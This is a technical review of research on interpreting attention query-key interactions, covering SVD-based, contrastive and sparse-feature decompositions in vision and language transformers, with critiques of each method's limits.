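### Similar and dissimilar patches in vision transformers

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) uses the SVD to study whether image patches attend to similar patches. It covers 16 models from six families, none with a causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

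They began with the attention maps of 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs. For one patch on the odd object and one on another object, they measured how much attention went to the same kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, attention to the same kind dominated in early layers, and attention to the background or the other kind grew in later ones. They don't mention correcting for how much of the image each category covers, though. If the objects are small, a head that attends evenly to the whole image puts most of its attention on the background, so the trend could partly reflect less selective attention.

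The second measurement uses only the model's weights. For each lookup, Pan and colleagues computed the cosine between its query and key directions, then averaged the cosines, weighting each by its singular value. A cosine of 1 means the lookup matches a feature with itself, a cosine of 0 means it links perpendicular features, and a cosine of -1 means it links opposite ones. The average was high in early layers and declined with depth, reaching 0 in some middle layers of some models. It rose again in the last few layers of several models, including DINO, which learns without labels, and the largest standard vision transformers.

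This average is closely related to the split. The trace of u_i v_i^T is u_i · v_i, so

Σ σ_i (u_i · v_i) / Σ σ_i = tr(M) / Σ σ_i = tr(S) / Σ σ_i.

The last step holds because the diagonal of A is zero. The numerator is the sum of the eigenvalues of S, and A affects only the denominator. Pan and colleagues' result therefore also shows that the positive eigenvalues of S outweigh the negative ones in early layers, and that this imbalance shrinks with depth.

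An average near zero is harder to interpret than a high one:

| Matrix | Lookups | Average cosine | Symmetric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| uu^T | u to u | 1 | 1 |
| -uu^T | u to -u | -1 | 1 |
| uv^T + vu^T | u to v, v to u | 0 | 1 |
| 3uv^T + vu^T | u to v, v to u | 0 | 0.8 |
| uv^T | u to v | 0 | 0.5 |
| uv^T - vu^T | u to v, v to -u | 0 | 0 |

An average of 0 is compatible with any symmetric share, and it doesn't guarantee attention to dissimilar tokens. For example, with M = uv^T, a token that has both features gives a high score to an exact copy of itself.

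Pan and colleagues also found the images that most strongly activate individual lookups. In one DINO head, a fish or other held object attends to the person holding it. In another, the lower part of a car attends to the upper part and the wheels. Splitting the matrix into S and A would divide such a lookup between them. However, they didn't remove any lookups to test whether the models' behavior changed as expected from the images.

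In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) followed up by separating position from content. On 5,000 images, they split each token vector into an overall average, an average for its position and a remainder that depends on the image. Interactions involving this remainder made up most of the scores in both a supervised model and DINOv2. Individual lookups tended to specialize in content, position or a mixture of the two.

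They also confirmed that query and key directions are more closely aligned in early layers than in late ones. But their comparison of the two models is contradictory. In the main text, they describe the supervised model's lookups as "nearly symmetric," but in a figure caption they say many of them link opposite directions. Lookups that link matching directions and lookups that link opposite directions are both purely symmetric in the sense of the split, but they have opposite effects on attention.

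### When singular vectors match features

The SVD always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's features are perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when these directions match the features. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that should attend when the query has one particular feature and the key has another. The trained M had a single large singular value, and the corresponding query and key directions matched the two features.

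They also prove that, for such a task, M has rank 1 and its query direction is proportional to C^-1 f, where f is the query feature's vector and C is the sum of each query-side feature vector's outer product with itself. The key direction has the same form. If the features spread equally in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along the feature. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from the feature, which reduces interference from the other features.

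The match also held in a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 one-way pairs of features. The features in these pairs became nearly perpendicular during training. If they were exactly perpendicular and M contained only these lookups, the symmetric share would be one half, the same as for random weights, so it would not reveal the structure that the SVD recovers.

But the experiment suits the SVD. The 20 pairs have different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, which helps the SVD separate them. If the strengths were equal, it could return arbitrary mixtures of the pairs. The SVD also merges pairs that share a feature. If verbs attend equally to subjects and objects, M = u(v + w)^T is a single lookup whose key direction combines the subject and object directions.

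The features of trained models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues derived an indirect test. If singular vectors match features, only a few of a head's lookups should contribute to the score of any given pair of tokens. They found evidence for this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

The largest singular values don't necessarily belong to the most important lookups. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, multiply each singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the lookup's two directions:

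importance = σ_i × sqrt(query variance × key variance).

They used this to find layers in seven models where many lookups are unimportant. On question answering, removing lookups from these layers lowered F1, an accuracy score out of 100, by at most 1.75 points, while doing the same in other layers lowered it by up to 50 points.

However, the formula doesn't account for preferences that all queries share. The softmax cancels a lookup's contribution if the keys don't vary along its key direction, but not if only the queries are constant, because the lookup still favors some keys over others. For example, the punctuation head with the matrix -ea^T has zero query variance, so the formula gives its only lookup an importance of zero, even though removing that lookup would make attention uniform.

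### Contrasting matches with mismatches

Instead of decomposing all of M, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate the part of a head's scores that depends on a chosen feature. They collect queries q with keys k that match them on this feature, and with keys that don't, while holding other factors as constant as possible. They then average the outer products qk^T within each group and subtract:

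ΔC = average of qk^T for matches - average of qk^T for mismatches.

The trace of ΔC is the average difference in score between matches and mismatches, before the usual division by the square root of n. The SVD of ΔC gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values make up 99 percent of the squared norm of ΔC.

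They tested the method on a task they built with known answers. A head sees 16 vectors, each encoding two hidden variables and one of ten labels. A separate query vector encodes the same hidden variable values as one of the 16, but in different directions, and the head has to retrieve the matching vector's label. The method found the correct number of dimensions for both variables when the head had enough room for them. When the head had too little room, it compressed the variables into shared dimensions and the method's estimates became unreliable.

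Lee and colleagues also swapped the relevant components of two keys. Doing this for both variables moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Swapping random components of the same size had a much smaller effect.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up just one dimension. Swapping these five dimensions between two keys moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item of the wrong category, so the head must also use other features.

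In a second test, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the box that holds a given object, such as the jam. Heads can find the box by its order in the list or by the object's identity. In the heads Lee and colleagues examined, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention to the wrong box.

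To see how much of a score these features explain, they split each query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, whose contributions add up to the score. In the one example they show, a visible part of the scores remains unexplained. They give no average over prompts or heads.

The size of the remainder also depends partly on arbitrary choices. If the order and identity directions overlap, the overlap counts toward whichever is removed first. Rewriting W_Q and W_K in a way that leaves every score unchanged can also change which directions are perpendicular, and therefore the three contributions. Such a rewrite doesn't affect S and A, but they can't separate order from identity, since either feature can contribute to both parts.

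### Scores as sums of feature products

Lee and colleagues have to choose a feature in advance. Kamath and colleagues instead start from thousands of features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's token vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each token vector becomes a sum of active features, a constant and an error:

x = Σ a_i f_i + b + e.

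If the key token y has feature activations c_j, multiplying out x^T M y gives one term

a_i c_j f_i^T M f_j

for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, along with terms for the constants and errors. These terms add up to the score exactly, so one can sort them by size and read off which pairs matter.

Kamath and colleagues used this to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. They found two groups of heads that compare the color with the fruit. In the "concordance" heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key together raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. The "discordance" heads do the opposite. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the queries of both groups, the concordance heads attended less to "banana," the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same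 heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

This is a stronger test than deleting S or A in general because it predicts which answer the model will give. But the method explains scores, and attention also depends on the scores of competing keys. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important negative terms at other positions. Their basic formula also leaves out rotary positions, and the error terms sometimes hide where a feature came from.

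The number of terms is another difficulty. If 50 features are active on each token, a single score is the sum of 2,500 products. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, point out that positive and negative products can offset each other, and that no interpretable way to describe attention that depends on this offsetting exists yet.

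Several heads can also contribute to the same link between features, and Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components often do. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on connections between tokens, until 0.22 percent remained. The loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, and far fewer heads contributed to each link. However, the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

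### Separate dictionaries for queries and keys

A sparse autoencoder trained on token vectors learns many features that a given attention layer ignores. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) trained two sets of features for GPT-2 small, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention maps of a whole layer. Under this goal, the three punctuation heads count as identical, which avoids a weakness of the split.

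They started with 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features, and learned which pairs were needed for each of the layer's 12 heads. Of the roughly 69 million combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head, 25,000 to 51,000 were enough to produce accurate attention maps. Most of the discarded combinations involved features that were never active, but 80 to 90 percent of the combinations of active features were also unnecessary.

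The dictionaries also distinguish between reasons for attending to the same token. In one head that attends to names, two query features link to the same key feature for names. One is active on titles that usually precede a name, and the other on words such as prepositions and conjunctions.

All three layers they studied used more key features than query features:

| Layer | Active query features | Active key features |
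|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

If every feature played both roles equally, the counts would be the same. The imbalance suggests that many features play one role more than the other, though it doesn't measure how large A is. Wynrow and Sharkey also warn that they probably didn't train the dictionaries optimally and that many feature pairs were hard to interpret.

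### Symmetry among feature pairs

None of these papers splits its feature pairs into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, but two report something close. Kamath and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of M tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. These eigenvalues add up to tr(M), which equals tr(S), the quantity that Pan and colleagues' average measures. So the positive eigenvalues of S outweigh the negative ones in concordance heads, and the reverse is true in discordance heads. This supports reading the positive part of S as matching, if "banana" and "yellow" have components in common. But Kamath and colleagues don't report how large A is in these heads or what happens when it is removed.

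In their artificial task, Lee and colleagues computed how strongly each hidden variable in the query interacts with each hidden variable in the key. The resulting table was symmetric when the variables were continuous, but not when they could only be 1 or -1. This symmetry differs from that of M because the task encodes the same variable in unrelated directions for queries and keys. M should therefore have a symmetric share of about one half even when the table is perfectly symmetric, so a head can match equal values of a variable without having a symmetric M.

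One could combine the two approaches by applying the split to a table of learned features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, already compute the ingredients for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. For each feature, they calculate the query and the key that it would produce in every head of the next layer. Multiplying the query of feature i by the key of feature j gives

T_ij = f_i^T M f_j.

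The average of T_ij and T_ji comes from S, and half their difference comes from A. In the banana example, this split would show whether "banana" as a query also gives "yellow" a high score.

Such a table supports predictions that the symmetric share can't. In the GPT-2 head that attends to related words but not to the same word, features for categories should have positive scores with themselves, and features that distinguish words within a category should have negative ones. In the head that links "iens" to "sap," a pair of features that scores high in one direction should usually not score high in the other.

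As with M, one should first remove preferences shared by all queries from the table, and a rotary model would need a separate table for each distance. Wynrow and Sharkey point out that two features can have a high score and still not matter if they never occur in the same text, or never in the right order. In a decoder-only model, comparing T_ij with T_ji is therefore informative only for features that occur in both orders.
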